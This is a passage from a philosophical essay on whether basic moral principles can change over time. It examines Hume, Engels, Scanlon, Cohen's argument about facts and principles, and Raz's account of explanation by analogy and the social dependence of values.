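It is less clear what Aristotle thinks changes. Lautner (2021), in *Aristotle and Natural Justice*, distinguishes two readings. On the weaker one, particular decisions vary but universal laws cover them all, which is the standard way to reconcile change with fixed principles. On the stronger one, the standards of justice vary too. Lautner favours the stronger reading but thinks the variation is limited. Aristotle believed that natural laws in the world below the moon hold only for the most part. Most animals have a gallbladder, for example, but seals do well without one. Lautner infers that natural justice likewise has exceptions and does not apply at all times. But a rule with exceptions need not change over time. It could be true in every century that most animals have a gallbladder, with the same exceptions each time.

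In *Can the law of nature be changed?*, Aquinas says that natural law can be added to, since divine and human laws have already added many useful things. Its first principles cannot stop belonging to it, but its secondary precepts, which are close to being conclusions drawn from those principles, sometimes can. These precepts are right in most cases, but special causes can get in the way. In the preceding article, Aquinas gives the example that one should normally return property left in one's care, but not if the owner wants it in order to attack one's country.

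Aquinas also discusses how changed circumstances can make the same behaviour a different kind of act. In the Bible, God tells the Israelites to carry off the Egyptians' vessels. Aquinas argues that this was not theft, because theft means taking something against its owner's will, and God owns everything. The prohibition on theft therefore still held. The same reasoning applies to an ordinary gift. If a man gives his neighbour a coat, the neighbour may take it, although taking it before it was given would have been theft.

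Aquinas says that human reason added private property and slavery because they were useful, and that nature provided neither, just as it did not provide clothes. By calling slavery an addition, he treats it as an arrangement that gave people new rights and duties, but it might have been only a practice that people wrongly believed to be legitimate. We need a further principle, beyond the distinction between addition and subtraction, to tell which additions are genuine.

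### Two rivers and a broken-down car

In Hume's *A Dialogue*, a traveller called Palamedes describes a country named Fourli, whose most admired citizen has killed his own child, married his sister and helped to murder a friend. He then reveals that he was describing the ancient Athenians and the assassination of Caesar. The narrator answers that the Rhine and the Rhone rise in the same mountain and gravity drives both, but the Rhine flows north and the Rhone south because the ground slopes in different directions.

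Hume mentions two kinds of case that fit this picture. In the first, circumstances make a quality more useful in one place than another. Luxury that would ruin a Swiss may encourage industry in France, so perhaps a Swiss really ought to live more plainly than a Frenchman. In the second, people only judge differently, like the two societies that disagree about whether executions deter crime. The Athenian father who leaves his baby to die says he loves it and that the poverty it would inherit is worse than death. He may share our principle that parents should spare their children great evils, but if he is wrong about poverty, the principle never permitted what he did.

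Hume's narrator mainly tries to show that people everywhere praise the same qualities, those that are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others. This is a claim about moral belief, so even if it is true, the shared standard could be mistaken. Palamedes also makes the good objection that Diogenes and Pascal were each generally admired in their own age, though Diogenes despised religion and indulged himself in public, while Pascal denied himself innocent pleasures even in private. The narrator answers that these were "artificial lives", and that an experiment which succeeds in air will not always succeed in a vacuum. But religion and philosophy have shaped much of what people have admired, and if the narrator can set aside every case where they did, his claim covers much less than it seemed to.

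In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that what is actually right can vary with conditions while the principles stay the same. He calls this view "parametric universalism" because the principles contain parameters, which are values that local conditions fill in. In Scanlon's example, leaving a driver stranded after a breakdown is a serious wrong in a place where people freeze to death overnight, but not in a safe country with a mild climate. The same principles apply in both places, but the weather changes what they require.

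Customs can also determine what a fixed principle requires. Scanlon argues that people need some principle to govern certain matters, but that several would do and nobody could reasonably reject any of them. If a community generally accepts one of these principles, it is wrong to break it merely because it is inconvenient. Suppose two towns need a rule about when a neighbour may enter a garden, and one requires people to knock while the other lets them in if the gate is open. Walking through an open gate without knocking is then wrong in the first town but allowed in the second. The view Raz calls "local relativism" is similar.

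Relativists can put their own view in this form. Kagan points out in *Answering Moral Skepticism* that, according to the relativist, there is a fact about what anyone should do, namely conform to their society's code. That looks like a single universal principle with one parameter, the society's code. Scanlon's principle differs in that it gives weight to a custom only if nobody could reasonably reject it. A town's custom of letting people enslave their neighbours would not meet that condition, but on the relativist's view the town's code would determine whether they may do so.

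### Is a principle without its conditions false or only idle?

A moral principle can stop applying without becoming false if the conditions that gave it its point disappear for good. Take the rule "don't take what belongs to someone else". In *Of Justice*, Hume imagines a world where nature supplies everyone with more than they could want. I would have no reason to call anything mine if I could replace it by stretching out my hand. People already treat air this way, and Hume notes that in a country with plenty of land and little water, people may own water but not land. In the world of plenty nobody owns anything, so nobody could break the rule. It would have no application, just as "feed your horse" has none for someone without a horse.

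Extreme scarcity is harder to classify. Hume says that after a shipwreck it is no crime to grab whatever might save one's life, whoever used to own it. Suppose a survivor clings to a merchant's barrel. Perhaps the merchant's ownership lapsed in the emergency, so the rule against taking other people's property again doesn't apply. Or perhaps the barrel is still the merchant's and the survivor may take it anyway. Then the unqualified rule is false, but it was false before the shipwreck too, because it had no exception for emergencies. The difference may matter later, since a survivor who used someone else's barrel might owe the owner something for it. Hume writes that extreme conditions "suspend" the obligation of justice, which favours the first description, but no true principle becomes false on either one.

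In *Anti-Dühring* (1877), Engels accepts that all societies with private ownership of movable goods must share the commandment "Thou shalt not steal". But in a society where only lunatics would ever steal, he says, people would laugh at a preacher who solemnly proclaimed it as an eternal truth. They probably would, but the commandment could still be true. People would also laugh at a host who solemnly told his dinner guests not to bite one another, even though guests shouldn't do that. Engels's society lacks a motive for stealing, whereas Hume's world of plenty lacks a reason for having property. If people in Engels's society still have things of their own, such as letters or a wedding ring, a lunatic who takes them may wrong their owners.

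Engels gives a good example of a principle with limits. According to Boyle's law, the volume of a gas at constant temperature varies inversely with its pressure. The chemist Regnault found that the law fails when pressure brings a gas close to turning into a liquid. Engels says it would have been childish for Regnault to conclude that Boyle's law was changeable and therefore an error, since it is roughly true within certain limits. By the same reasoning, a rule about property could hold wherever the right conditions exist, and a society without those conditions would not refute it. Engels would reply that we shouldn't be sure we have found the limits, and that the truths about society which hold for all time are mostly platitudes. That is a reason to be modest about which principles are fixed, but it doesn't show that none are.

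Hume thought that such cases counted against philosophers like Cudworth, who derived morality from eternal relations that reason can discover. In the part of his *Treatise* reprinted as *Justice and Property*, he points out that if people were far more generous and goods far more abundant, this "wou'd entirely alter our duties and obligations". He challenges his opponents to show how the supposedly eternal relations would have changed. They can answer that the eternal relation is conditional. It links certain circumstances to certain duties, and only the circumstances would be different. This answer meets Hume's challenge, though it doesn't prove that such a relation exists.

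It therefore matters a great deal which condition we attach to a duty. Hume thinks that we owe justice only where justice is useful to society, and he imagines rational creatures too weak to make us feel the effects of their resentment. He says we ought to treat them gently, but that they could have no property or rights against us. Many readers will think this is the wrong condition, because a creature's inability to fight back is no reason to deny it rights. This dispute is about what the fixed principle is, so we cannot settle it by observing how circumstances vary.

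### Sorting the effects of technology

New technology is one of the main sources of new social conditions. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (Danaher and Sætra 2023) describes six mechanisms by which technology changes moral beliefs and practices, but leaves open whether moral truth is the same at all times. For each of the paper's examples, we can ask whether the technology changed a condition on which a duty depends, or only what people thought or could get away with. The answer often differs between examples of the same mechanism.

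| What the technology does | A case where duties may change | A case where only beliefs or behaviour change |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds options** | With a mobile phone, someone can answer an urgent call when away from home | People come to see a concert as something to record and share |
| **Changes costs** | Contraception makes an unwanted pregnancy much less likely | Anonymous commenters risk less by insulting people, and do it more |
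| **Enables new relationships** | People can help or harm strangers who were once out of reach | People who get to know distant strangers start to think that strangers matter |
| **Changes burdens and expectations** | Labour-saving machines free time for other work | Employers come to expect an answer to every email at night |
| **Shifts power** | Car buyers can look up prices, so they depend less on the seller for information | Car sellers lie less because a customer can hang up |
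| **Changes perception** | A heart monitor shows that someone needs help | An ultrasound image makes a foetus look like an independent being |

The row about costs shows why the distinction matters. Danaher and Sætra cite estimates that contraception cut the yearly risk of unwanted pregnancy from over 85% to less than 5%. If sex outside marriage was ever wrong because it was likely to produce a child nobody could support, that reason is now much weaker. Online anonymity makes rudeness less risky for the person being rude, but the insult hurts as much as before, so the duty not to insult people is unaffected. Danaher and Sætra also report an argument that contraception indirectly reduced the stigma of having a child outside marriage, because more people had sex outside marriage and some of them had children anyway. The lower risk of pregnancy cannot justify this reduction in stigma, so if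 the change was right, it must have been for another reason, such as that the stigma was always unfair.

Van de Poel, who also discusses the pill, distinguishes accounts that only assess changes in what people value from accounts on which moral values themselves can change. An unchanging concern for the welfare of children would be enough to explain why the lower risk of pregnancy matters, so this case doesn't require the second kind of account.

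It can be hard to tell whether new information changes our circumstances or only our beliefs about them. People once thought nothing of taking several long-haul flights a year, and many now have doubts because they know more about the climate. This looks like a change in belief, since the flights did their damage before anyone knew about it. The information from a heart monitor, by contrast, is part of what makes it possible to help, because nobody can respond to an irregular heartbeat they can't detect.

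Sometimes a technology also leads people to redefine the words in a principle. Mechanical ventilators made it possible to keep a body's organs working after the brain had stopped, which led to a new understanding of death as brain death. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, argues that concepts such as "brain death" help determine a technology's moral effects. A rule against removing vital organs from the living will permit different operations if doctors count different patients as dead. But the new definition can justify those operations only if there is a morally important difference between a patient whose brain has stopped for good and one whose brain has not. If there were no such difference, and doctors had adopted the definition merely to obtain more organs, their duties to those patients would not have changed.

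## Must an unchanging principle lie behind every moral change?

In the cases of the epidemic, the flood fund and the loan, a principle that held all along explains why people's duties changed. The central argument against basic change is that no moral change makes sense unless such a principle explains it.

Suppose someone tells us that it became wrong last March to read other people's letters. We would ask why, and "it just did" would not be much of an answer. If they explain that people used to write letters only to be read aloud in the market square, and in March began to confide in them, the change makes sense. But it makes sense because people should not pry into what others want to keep private, and presumably that was already true in February. The argument generalizes from such cases:

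1. If a moral principle begins to hold, there is an explanation of why it holds now and did not hold before.
2. The explanation must cite some difference between the two times, such as a new danger or a new practice.
3. A difference of this kind can explain the new principle only together with a further moral principle that makes the difference matter.
4. The new principle then holds because of the further one, so it is not basic.
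5. Therefore, no basic principle begins to hold.

The same argument applies to a principle that stops holding. If someone says the further principle was also new, we can repeat the argument for it.

Premise 1 expresses what Raz calls the intelligibility of morality. As Strahovnik (2018) explains in *Raz on Reasons, Principles and Guiding*, Raz holds that nothing in morality is arbitrary, so if two situations differ morally, some further difference between them explains why. This requires more than supervenience, the thesis that there is no moral difference between two cases without some non-moral difference. If theft were wrong except on days with an odd number of sunspots, supervenience would be satisfied, because the days when theft was permissible would always differ from the others in their sunspots. But nobody would understand why sunspots should affect whether theft is wrong. Raz denies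 that supervenience can account for the intelligibility of morality.

Someone could consistently reject Premise 1 and say that some moral changes have no explanation. But they would then have to take seriously the possibility that the duty of easy rescue will lapse next week for no reason. Premise 3 is a better one to challenge. G. A. Cohen argued carefully for a very similar claim.

### Cohen on promises

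Cohen's article *Facts and Principles* (2003) is not about change. His main opponent was the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that even the first principles of justice depend on general facts about human life. According to Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, which discusses the version in Cohen's later book, Cohen uses "principle" for a general directive about what people ought or ought not to do. A "fact" is any other truth that someone could reasonably think supports a principle. He then argues as follows:

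- Whenever a fact supports a principle, there is an explanation of why it does.
- That explanation invokes or implies a more ultimate principle, which a person could go on accepting even if they denied the fact.
- The series of more ultimate principles cannot go on forever.
- So every principle that rests on a fact also rests on a principle that does not rest on any fact.

Cohen calls a principle of the last sort "fact-insensitive". His example, which Ronzoni and Valentini (2008) set out in *On the Meta-ethical Status of Constructivism*, concerns promises. Someone thinks that people should keep their promises because only then can people safely pursue their projects. A builder, for instance, can hardly take the old roof off a house if the timber merchant may not deliver. This fact may support keeping promises because we ought to help people pursue their projects. Discovering that builders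 manage perfectly well with unreliable merchants would remove this reason for keeping promises, but it would not undermine the principle about helping people.

That principle may in turn rest on a fact, such as that people can be happy only if they can pursue their own projects. But this fact supports the principle only if we should promote people's happiness. Perhaps no fact supports the principle about happiness. If one does, Cohen will ask why it does, and the answer will be yet another principle.

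He gives two reasons for thinking that the questions must come to an end. Few people will believe that principles rest on further principles without end, and someone who could never finish explaining why she holds her principles would not really know why she holds them. The second reason is weak if the question is what makes the principles true, since a principle might rest on an endless series that nobody could survey. But an endless series would not help someone defend basic change, because it would contain no basic principles.

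Cohen claims less than he may seem to. His conclusion is conditional. It states what follows if facts support principles, and leaves open whether any principles are true. It applies to anyone's principles, correct or not, provided that the person clearly grasps what they are and why she holds them. He also takes no side on whether moral truths exist independently of us. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a response to the original article, concludes that his thesis threatens naturalism, roughly the view that morality is part of the natural world, only if one adds further commitments. A fact-insensitive principle can still mention facts, as Pogge thinks Cohen would probably accept. For example, "Relieve pain where you can" refers to pain, but its truth does not depend on how much pain there is in the world.

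Cohen also sets aside what he calls rules of regulation, which governments or societies adopt, and often change, for their effects. A city might limit cars to 30 kilometres an hour because slower cars kill fewer pedestrians, and raise the limit once cars have better brakes. In Cohen's view, people judge these effects by principles that are not themselves tools for producing effects, and he accuses Rawls of confusing such principles with rules of regulation.

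Mandle worries that this leaves nothing to justify the ultimate principles. If facts cannot justify them, only other principles could, and then they would not be ultimate. He adds that our most secure moral judgments are about people like us, in circumstances like ours. Cohen himself finds it "bewildering" to ask which principles would suit adults who lived for only twenty-four hours.

In the discussion below Mandle's essay, the philosopher Tom Hurka replies that Cohen is talking about explanation. Seeing a ball fall justifies my belief that it fell, but gravity explains why it fell. Similarly, our judgments about ordinary people can be good evidence for a principle without making it true. Hurka's distinction also matters for the argument about change, which concerns what makes a new principle hold rather than how people come to believe it.

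### Could a fact-insensitive principle change?

In *Facts, Principles, and (Real) Politics*, Rossi takes Cohen's view to imply that facts about feasibility or human nature do not constrain our ultimate principles. It may seem to follow that nothing in history could change them either.

But this doesn't follow. Suppose that people ought to relieve suffering, that this principle does not rest on any fact, and that it stops holding at noon tomorrow. No fact supports the principle before noon or undermines it afterward, so the lapse is consistent with everything Cohen says. The claim that moral changes have explanations does rule it out. If neither a fact nor a further principle bears on whether people ought to relieve suffering, nothing could explain why the principle lapsed at noon.

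Conversely, a principle can rest on a fact and still hold at all times. People should not promise to be in two distant towns at the same hour, partly because nobody can be in two places at once, and that fact is unlikely to change.

Cohen's argument therefore bears on change only when we combine it with intelligibility. Even then, the result may be too easy to reach. If a fact F supports a principle P, we can always form the conditional "if F, then P", which seems to hold whether or not F is true. Any change in P would then have an unchanging conditional behind it. Kofman (2012) objects in *How Insensitive* that such conditionals are trivial and explain nothing.

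In Cohen's example the conditional would be "if people can safely pursue their projects only when promises are kept, then people should keep their promises." This doesn't explain why the fact supports the principle, because it only repeats that it does. The principle that we should help people pursue their projects is more informative. It also implies that we should lend a neighbour a ladder. Kofman thinks that facts can also explain a principle by showing what is valuable in a situation. For example, if we heard about a woman who gave up her job because a friend had promised her another, which never came, we might see why promises matter without placing the case under any more general principle.

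Someone who denies that basic moral principles can change therefore needs a principle that explains the moral change. It isn't enough for the principle to be a conditional that held both before and after the change, or to include the date of the change.

### Could a procedure take the principle's place?

Constructivists think that moral principles are valid because a suitable procedure would select them. In Rawls's version, imaginary people choose principles for their society without knowing what position they will have in it. They do know general facts about how societies work, which Rawls says they need in order to choose. If these facts were different, they might choose different principles. A constructivist can therefore say that facts support principles through the procedure, and that no more basic principle is needed.

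Cohen asks why anyone should accept the procedure's results. In Rawls's case, he thinks the reason is that the procedure treats people as free and equal, and that treating people this way is a moral principle the procedure did not produce.

Ronzoni and Valentini suggest that the series could instead end in a methodological principle, which tells us how to arrive at moral principles but does not directly tell us how to act. In their version, people ought to act on the principles that the procedure delivers because the procedure is the best way to justify principles without appealing to independent moral facts. We should avoid appealing to such facts because nobody has compelling proof that they do or don't exist. The lack of proof matters because, when theorizing, we should not start from assumptions that go beyond what we can plausibly claim to know. They think this last requirement applies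 in every field of knowledge, so they do not count it as a substantive moral principle.

If they are right, a basic moral principle can change, although they are not discussing change. On their account, "act on the principles that the procedure delivers" would be basic because no further *moral* principle would lie above it, yet it would depend on nobody having a compelling proof about moral facts. If a philosopher found such a proof in 2300, the principle would lose its support, and the rule about theorizing would explain why. That rule would have held all along, but it isn't a moral rule, so a basic moral principle would have changed for an intelligible reason.

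A rule about theorizing probably cannot do so much, though. Ronzoni and Valentini imagine three people who have to live together. One wants a hierarchy, another wants ginger-haired people to get a larger share, and the third wants equality. None can prove the others wrong. If one proposes that everybody obey Rex, the others have no reason to agree, because Rex has no better access to the truth than they do. Ronzoni and Valentini say it would be irrational for Rex to impose his will on them, because he would be acting on a principle that goes beyond what anyone can claim to know.

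But Rex might have an army and no theory. He might admit that he can't prove he ought to rule, and say he only wants their grain. He hasn't started from an unproved assumption about morality, so he doesn't seem to have broken the rule about theorizing. To show that he acts wrongly, we seem to need the principle that people owe a justification to those they coerce, which looks like just the sort of moral principle Cohen expected to find.

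Ronzoni and Valentini could correctly reply that Rex isn't even trying to act legitimately, but then their rule binds only people who already want to live on terms that others could accept. They concede that they have only sketched how a methodological principle might generate a principle that guides action, though Cohen has not shown that this is impossible.

### Must every link be a further premise?

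*Explanation and Justification* follows the political philosopher David Miller in arguing that a fact cannot support anything without a further principle, because the inference would be incomplete. For example, "People can safely pursue their projects only if promises are kept, so people should keep their promises" is not valid as it stands, because the conclusion contains a "should" and the premise does not. The conclusion follows if we add that people should do what is needed for others to pursue their projects safely.

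Robert Jubb, another critic of Cohen, accepts this as a point about logic but denies that it tells us much about actual justifications. Logic can show that an argument is valid, but not that its premises are true, and any inference becomes valid if we add the right premise. "Grass is green, so you should pay your debts" becomes valid if we add "if grass is green, you should pay your debts", but adding that premise does not justify paying debts. One can reply to Jubb that a justification still needs a completing principle, even if having one is not enough because the principle must also be true. That seems right, but it does not settle which part of the completed argument explains the conclusion.

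A more radical doubt comes from Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). Achilles presents the tortoise with a short argument:

- A: Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. So Achilles gets it to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. The tortoise accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add another premise, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true, and he never finishes. The usual lesson is that the step from premises to conclusion can't just be another premise, and that at some point a person has to draw the conclusion.

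Moral reasons might work in a similar way. When a woman sees a child drowning and concludes that she should pull the child out, the danger may support her conclusion directly, without a principle to connect them. If facts can also support principles directly, then a principle can hold because of a fact without depending on a further principle. It would be basic, and it could start or stop holding when the fact changed, so premise 3 of the argument against change would be false.

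A defender of Cohen will point out that Carroll's argument was already valid before Achilles added any premises, whereas the step from the child's danger to the woman's duty is not valid as it stands. This difference is real but may not be decisive, because we can infer that a scarf is red from the fact that it is scarlet, and it would be pedantic to insist on adding the premise that scarlet things are red first.

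The bigger problem is that a link can be unchanging even if it isn't a premise. Suppose that a child's danger always supports a duty to rescue it. Whether we treat this as a principle or as a rule for drawing conclusions, it held before the child fell in and will hold after someone pulls it out. An opponent of basic change can say that the rule is the unchanging element and that the woman's duty is in effect derived from it. And if danger only began to support rescue at some date, we would want to know why. Carroll's regress may show that Cohen's series can end in something other than a premise, but it does not explain how a link of either kind could change.

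### Raz's appeal to analogy

Cohen challenged his critics to explain satisfactorily, without invoking a more ultimate principle, why a fact supports a principle. Raz replies to a similar challenge about moral change in an essay posted in 2017 and collected in *The Roots of Normativity* (2022). He accepts Premise 1 but not the conclusion.

Raz's reason is that there is more than one kind of explanation. A subsumptive explanation shows that a case is an instance of a general principle, as when we say that reading someone else's letters is wrong because prying is wrong. An explanation by analogy makes something intelligible by likening it to something we already understand. If an analogy with an older principle can explain a new one, the change makes sense even though the new principle is not an instance of a general principle that held throughout.

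The following example is not Raz's. In a village, people lend one another grain and sometimes cancel a debt after a bad harvest. Once a lender has cancelled a debt, it is wrong for him to demand the grain. But the villagers have no practice of forgiving injuries. When someone hurts them, they take revenge, accept compensation or hold a grudge. Gradually, some begin to tell those who have hurt them, "I won't hold this against you." After a while, a new principle holds: people who have forgiven a wrong should not keep using it as a grievance.

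This principle is a little puzzling, because someone who brings up a forgiven injury in an argument may be saying something true. But a lender who has cancelled a debt can no longer use the loan to demand grain, even though the loan really took place. Similarly, a victim who has forgiven an injury can no longer use it to demand another apology.

The new principle differs in some ways from the old one. A victim cannot sell her grievance to somebody else, as a lender can sell a debt. A lender can also cancel a debt in a moment, but someone who sincerely forgives on Monday might wake up furious on Tuesday. The principle about forgiveness has to make some allowance for this anger. The villagers couldn't work out how much from the rule about debts, so they would have to think about what injuries do to people.

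### Does the analogy hide a general principle?

An opponent of basic change will say that only some likenesses matter. Debts and injuries are alike in many irrelevant ways, such as involving at least two people. If the likeness that matters is that a person can give up a claim in both cases, this must be because people should not press claims they have given up. That principle covers both debts and injuries, and it held before anyone in the village forgave anybody. So the duty not to bring up forgiven wrongs is derived, like the duty to contribute to a flood fund.

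But the general principle is false as it stands. Suppose a mother tells her son that he needn't phone her every Sunday. A year later she is lonely and asks him to start again. She is pressing a claim she gave up, and she does nothing wrong. We could restrict the principle to claims given up for good. But then it doesn't explain why someone who forgives an injury gives up her grievance for good, rather than suspending it as the mother suspended her claim to the phone calls. To answer that, we would probably ask again whether forgiving is more like cancelling a debt or excusing someone from a phone call.

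A better candidate is the principle that people should not upset expectations they have deliberately encouraged. A friend who thinks we have forgiven him may stop apologizing and start confiding in us again, and it would be cruel to let him do so and then reopen the matter. The principle also helps explain other wrongs, including breaking promises. But a victim may forgive a man who never believes she has forgiven him and expects nothing from her. If it would still be wrong for her to use the old grievance against him, expectations cannot fully explain why. Opponents may still find a better principle.

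Raz's earlier work seems to support them. As Strahovnik reconstructs it, Raz argued that because moral differences are intelligible, it must be possible in principle to find general principles, though perhaps very complex ones, that take in all the explanations of those differences. Some principle should then cover both debts and injuries. One could object to this inference. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Value, Respect, and Attachment* objects to a similar step in that book, from the claim that value must be explicable to the claim that adequate explanations cite only universal properties. But Raz says in the same book that the universality of values does not rule out their changing over time, so he evidently saw no conflict.

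We don't have to see an unchanging principle behind every moral change, because a general statement can cover a case without explaining it. "Everyone in this room is over forty" covers Ann and Bob, but it doesn't explain why either of them is over forty. *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* draws a related distinction, arguing that moral principles explain some things that generalizations cannot explain in their own right. Suppose we know that certain claims lapse permanently only because we have compared each of them with a cancelled debt. A general statement about such claims then just summarizes those comparisons. Someone who thinks an unchanging principle lies behind the change needs a principle that we could understand and accept without making the comparisons first.

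Another of Raz's earlier views is harder to reconcile with moral change. He held that a complete reason in one case must be the same reason in every other case. For instance, the fact that an action gives pleasure is usually a reason to do it, but not if the pleasure is sadistic. Raz infers that the pleasure was never the complete reason, because a complete reason would include everything relevant to the action's value. If "every other case" includes past cases, it seems that whatever is now a complete reason for not bringing up forgiven wrongs must always have been one.

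Strahovnik quotes Raz's definition of a complete reason as all the facts stated by the premises needed in a sound deductive argument for the conclusion that someone has a reason to do something. If one of those premises is the new principle about forgiveness, then people who lived before the principle held lacked part of the reason, and Raz's two views are consistent. The definition does not explain why the new principle began to hold, and that explanation still depends on the analogy.

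### Good analogies, bad analogies and dates

Some analogies are persuasive but wrong. In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer likened the authority of kings to that of fathers. If a nation came to believe from this comparison that subjects owe their king the obedience of small children, we could explain the belief, but the subjects would not have acquired that duty. The obvious objection is that small children need someone to make decisions for them and most adults don't. To see why this difference matters, we seem to rely on a general principle about what can give one person authority over another. A defender of Raz can answer that noticing such differences is part of comparing well, but they still need to explain when a difference matters, which is hard to do without stating principles.

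An analogy may also explain something only in the sense that it helps people understand it. Raz (2007) suggests in *Reasons* that an explanation is good if it is accessible to the people it addresses, given who they are and what they could reasonably be expected to do to understand it. The comparison with debts might be a good explanation in this sense for villagers who know a lot about grain. But it could still be just a way of discovering the principle about forgiveness, and have nothing to do with what makes the principle hold, as watching balls fall is a way of discovering gravity.

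Even a perfect analogy between injuries and debts does not explain why the principle changed when it did, because injuries were just as much like debts a century before the villagers began to forgive. So the explanation must combine the analogy with the new practice of forgiving. An opponent can then ask why the two together should produce a new principle. The natural answer is that when a new practice is relevantly like an old one, a similar principle applies to it. But this sounds suspiciously like a general principle that held all along.

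Carroll's dialogue is more useful to Raz here than it was to Cohen's other critics. Raz can say that this sentence only describes how explanation by analogy works, just as C in the dialogue only describes how A and B lead to Z. The villagers have a duty not to bring up forgiven wrongs, but no second duty to apply similar principles to similar practices. The sentence also has very little content, since it does not specify which practices are relevantly alike. Like Kofman's trivial conditional, it would be true whatever the new principle was, so it can hardly explain that principle.

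This seems a fair reply, but it leaves unclear how closely the analogy ties the new principle to the old one. If the principle about forgiveness holds *because of* the principle about debts, it depends on a further moral principle and so is not basic. If it doesn't, we may wonder what the analogy has explained. If the villagers gave up lending altogether, it would surely still be wrong to bring up forgiven injuries, which suggests that the new principle does not hold because of the old one.

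A word's new meaning can become independent of its old one in this way. People called a computer's pointing device a mouse because it looked like one, and someone who has never heard of the animal can now use the word correctly. The resemblance makes the new meaning intelligible, but usage keeps it in force. A defender of basic change has to find something that keeps a moral principle in force, and they cannot say it is a society's approval unless they accept relativism.

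### Are moral properties too strange to change?

Raz also rejects some other objections, which he considers more briefly. One is that normative properties are queer, a word that recalls J. L. Mackie's 1977 argument that objective values would be utterly different from anything else in the universe. Another is that normative properties have no connection with the rest of reality, and so cannot play any part in explanations. If moral principles belonged to a separate realm, presumably nothing that happens in this one could change them.

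The charge of queerness does not support the view that moral principles are fixed. Unchanging moral properties would be at least as strange as changing ones, so someone who finds the charge convincing should doubt whether there are any objective moral principles.

Morality also seems clearly connected to ordinary events. An act is cruel, for example, because of what it does to the victim. People who believe in unchanging principles accept this, since their principles connect duties to circumstances. So they can't argue that events are the wrong sort of thing to make a moral difference. They have to say that events affect only derived duties, but that is the point in dispute.

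Philosophers argue about whether injustice can cause anything. A tax revolt, for example, may have happened because the tax was unjust, or only because people thought it was. But an explanation of moral change runs in the opposite direction, from events to principles, and it need not be causal. When Socrates died in prison, his wife Xanthippe became a widow at that moment, wherever she was. His death explains her new status because of what it is to be a widow, and no causal process had to reach her from the cell. Likewise, if a new practice can bring a new moral principle with it, the practice need not cause the principle. The example will not satisfy an opponent of basic change, however, because the rule that a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies held long before Socrates died, and the explanation relies on it.

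## Do values come into being with social practices, and does that make them relative?

Opera developed in Italy around 1600. In *The Practice of Value*, Raz argues that the excellence special to opera began when opera did. He thinks that such a value needs a social practice to bring it into being, but doesn't need anyone's approval to remain a value. A defender of basic moral change would like to say the same about moral principles, to avoid the relativist view that a principle holds only while a society approves of it.

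### How a form of excellence can begin

Raz divides his view into two theses. The *special* social dependence thesis is that some values exist only if social practices sustain them or once did. The *general* thesis is that all values, with some exceptions, depend on social practices, either because the special thesis applies to them or because they depend on other values to which it applies.

A practice sustains a value if people behave roughly as they would if they were aware of the value, and do so because they openly believe it is worthwhile. They don't need to understand what is good about it. Suppose villagers sing together at every harvest because they think it pleases a rain god. There is no rain god, but the singing is beautiful. If the villagers knew that the real value of their singing was its beauty, they would keep singing in much the same way, so their practice sustains that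 value. Commuters who crowd under a bridge whenever it rains do not sustain a value of companionship, because they are only trying to keep dry.

Raz's main argument for the special thesis is that it fits how we think about such values. He asks whether Haydn, when he transformed the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had always existed unnoticed, and he expects us to find this odd. He also points out that a person can't understand what an opera is without understanding something about what makes one good, such as that the words and music should enrich each other's meaning. The art form and its standard therefore seem to come into being together.

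Raz argues that society shapes both the feelings and the actions appropriate to intimate friendship, though friendship is a harder case because two people in any society might seem able to become close friends just by caring about each other. For instance, a woman who tells someone a secret may be showing trust, but only if they both understand confiding as something friends do. In *Joseph Raz*, a memoir, Finnis (2025) quotes a similar suggestion that people who lack the concept of a gift arguably cannot give one, because a thing is a gift only if someone intends it as one.

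Someone who thinks that standards never begin can reply that a conditional standard already held in 1500: if anyone ever writes an opera, its words and music should enrich each other. This reply is hard to refute, but anyone who accepts it must also accept countless other standards for things nobody has invented, as with a basic principle about flood funds. Raz admits that it is somewhat awkward to think of values as existing at all. His examples show that we naturally think of some values as having a beginning, but they don't prove that the conditional standard didn't hold earlier.

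### What the practice explains

Raz denies that if values come from social practices, we have to approve of whatever people do. The practices that make friendship possible also make betrayal possible, and we can't tell which is good from a neutral description of those practices. Suppose we define friendship by how often people visit, how long they talk and how much they know about each other. A swindler who visits a lonely widow every Sunday would meet the definition. To explain why he isn't her friend, we have to mention things like loyalty and concern, which are themselves values. Raz therefore does not reduce values to facts about behaviour.

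A practice is also not enough to create a value, even when the value could not exist without it. If a town holds public floggings and everyone there considers them a noble festival, we can still use everything we know to argue that the festival is vile.

Raz also distinguishes his view from conventionalism, the view that things are valuable because people generally value them. Some things are partly like this. Flowers are a suitable birthday present partly because people think they are. But nobody thinks that lilies are beautiful *because* other people admire them, even though we might not have admired them without a certain upbringing. Similarly, a historian can explain why opera appeared when it did, but a critic explaining why it is worth having will talk about how it combines music, acting and words. The practice of opera helps to explain why the value exists, but it is not what makes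 operas good.

The critic mentions more general values in the explanation, so one might suspect that opera only gave people a new way to achieve something already valuable. Raz answers that a specific form of excellence often consists in a particular mixture of qualities. A good romantic comedy may be optimistic, generous about people and well plotted. Other kinds of drama may be too, but part of what makes the romantic comedy good is the way it combines these qualities. This seems right, although it makes the new value more dependent on the old ones than the phrase "came into being" might suggest.

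Raz thinks a value created by a social practice can survive the end of that practice. The Athenian practices around tragedy disappeared long ago, but people who read the plays can still appreciate their excellence. People can even forget a value and rediscover it from records.

Bernard Williams objected to this part of the theory in a comment included in the 2003 book of Raz's lectures. As Domazet (2009) reports in *On What Value, My Lord?*, Williams complained that Raz explains what it takes for a value to begin but not what it is for the value to go on existing. The objection has some force. Once a practice has existed, it will always be true that it existed, so Raz's condition can never lapse. But the condition is only necessary, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the value will always exist.

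### How standards drift

Raz's third lecture is about how such standards change once they exist. People learn most of what they know about friendship from other people and could not put all of it into words, so a practice leaves some matters open. Suppose everyone in a town agrees that friends should be loyal and honest, but disagrees about whether a loyal friend volunteers unwelcome truths. Some think a man should tell his friend that her novel is dull, while others think he should wait until she asks. Both views may fit everything the townspeople agree on, and both may describe an attractive kind of friendship.

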